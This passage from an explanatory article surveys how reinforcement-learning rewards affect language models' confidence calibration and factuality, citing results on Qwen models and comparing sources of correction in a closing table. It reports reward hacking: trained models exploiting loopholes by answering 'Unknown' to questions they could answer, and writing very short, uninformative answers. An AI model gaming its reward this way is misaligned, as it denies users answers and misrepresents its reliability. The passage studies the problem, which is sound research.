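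Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested whether models exploit this loophole. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on questions about a set of texts, some of which they had removed. A model rewarded only for right answers scored 21.0% on the hardest questions and 62.7% on the easiest. With the double penalty, those scores fell to 9.6% and 53.0%. The single penalty did not cause this loss, with scores of 20.3% and 63.2%. With the Brier penalty alone, accuracy fell to almost zero. Models trained on rewards with the loophole sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence.

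Answering "Unknown" is more truthful than inventing an answer, but these models also gave "Unknown" for questions they could have answered. The resulting loss of accuracy was hard to predict. The double penalty barely reduced accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but drove it to nearly zero on another.

With the single penalty, stated confidence closely matched accuracy on mathematics, while the model trained only for right answers was overconfident. Accuracy was about the same in both, so compared with an ordinary reward for correctness, the scoring rule improved only the model's reports of its own reliability. This could still help a developer who uses confidence to select pseudo-labels, but Tan, Lin and colleagues warn that grading errors may carry over into the model's confidence.

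### Rewards from retrieved documents

Many factual claims have no answer key, but a developer can check them against documents. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on real user requests, after saving up to ten relevant web pages for each. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, compared each answer with the most relevant passages. The answer received a reward of 1 if Qwen3-32B found no contradictions and 0 if it found any.

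The share of wrong claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, and the share of wrong short answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Llama 1 lost 28% of its correct claims when trained on its own confidence, though the comparison is rough because the models and methods differ.

The model learned which claims to leave out but showed little sign of learning new facts. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, wrong answers fell from 71% to 27%, mainly because the model now declined to answer 55% of the questions. Right answers fell from about 20% to 18%. When the model had to guess, it was right 20.6% of the time, compared with 20.2% before training.

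One reason is that "I don't know" earns the same reward as a right answer and is easier to learn. Another is that correcting one isolated fact does little to correct others, so PopQA would probably not show whether the model had learned the facts that came up in its training.

The reward also fails to penalize false claims that the saved pages do not contradict. When the penalty for moving away from the starting model was too weak, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers. Checking answers also takes time and compute. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes the usual approach, which checks each claim separately with web searches, as very time-consuming. Chen, Asai and colleagues checked the whole answer at once, which was two to four times faster, but they still ran four copies of the 32-billion-parameter model to do it. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses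 their method as one of two baselines.

When a claim can be calculated, checking it with a program is more exact and uses fewer resources. A short script can confirm that 17 July 1955 was a Sunday, but not what happened that day.

### What each source does to a repeated error

Suppose a model names Sydney as Australia's capital every time. The sources differ in what they can do about it:

| Outside source | Effect on the model that always says Sydney | Main cost | Its own errors |
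|---|---|---|---|
| True label, used as a reward | None, since every sample gets the same reward | An expert's time for each label | Mistakes in the answer key |
| Second model, used as a detector | A warning, if the second model knows better | Running the second model, and labelled answers for the probe | Misconceptions that both models learned |
| Answer key, used to train confidence | It still says Sydney, but with less confidence | An answer key for the training questions | Grading mistakes, and loopholes in the reward |
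| Retrieved documents, used as a reward | It may learn to say "I don't know", if some samples already do | Searches, and a large model to compare texts | Missing or mistaken documents, and missed contradictions |
| Program, used as a reward | None, since no calculation gives a country's capital | Little computing power | Mistakes in turning the claim into code |

None of these makes the model answer "Canberra", because that answer never appears among its samples. To correct the error, the developer has to give the model the right answer, either by fine-tuning on it or, when a user asks the question, by supplying a document that contains it.
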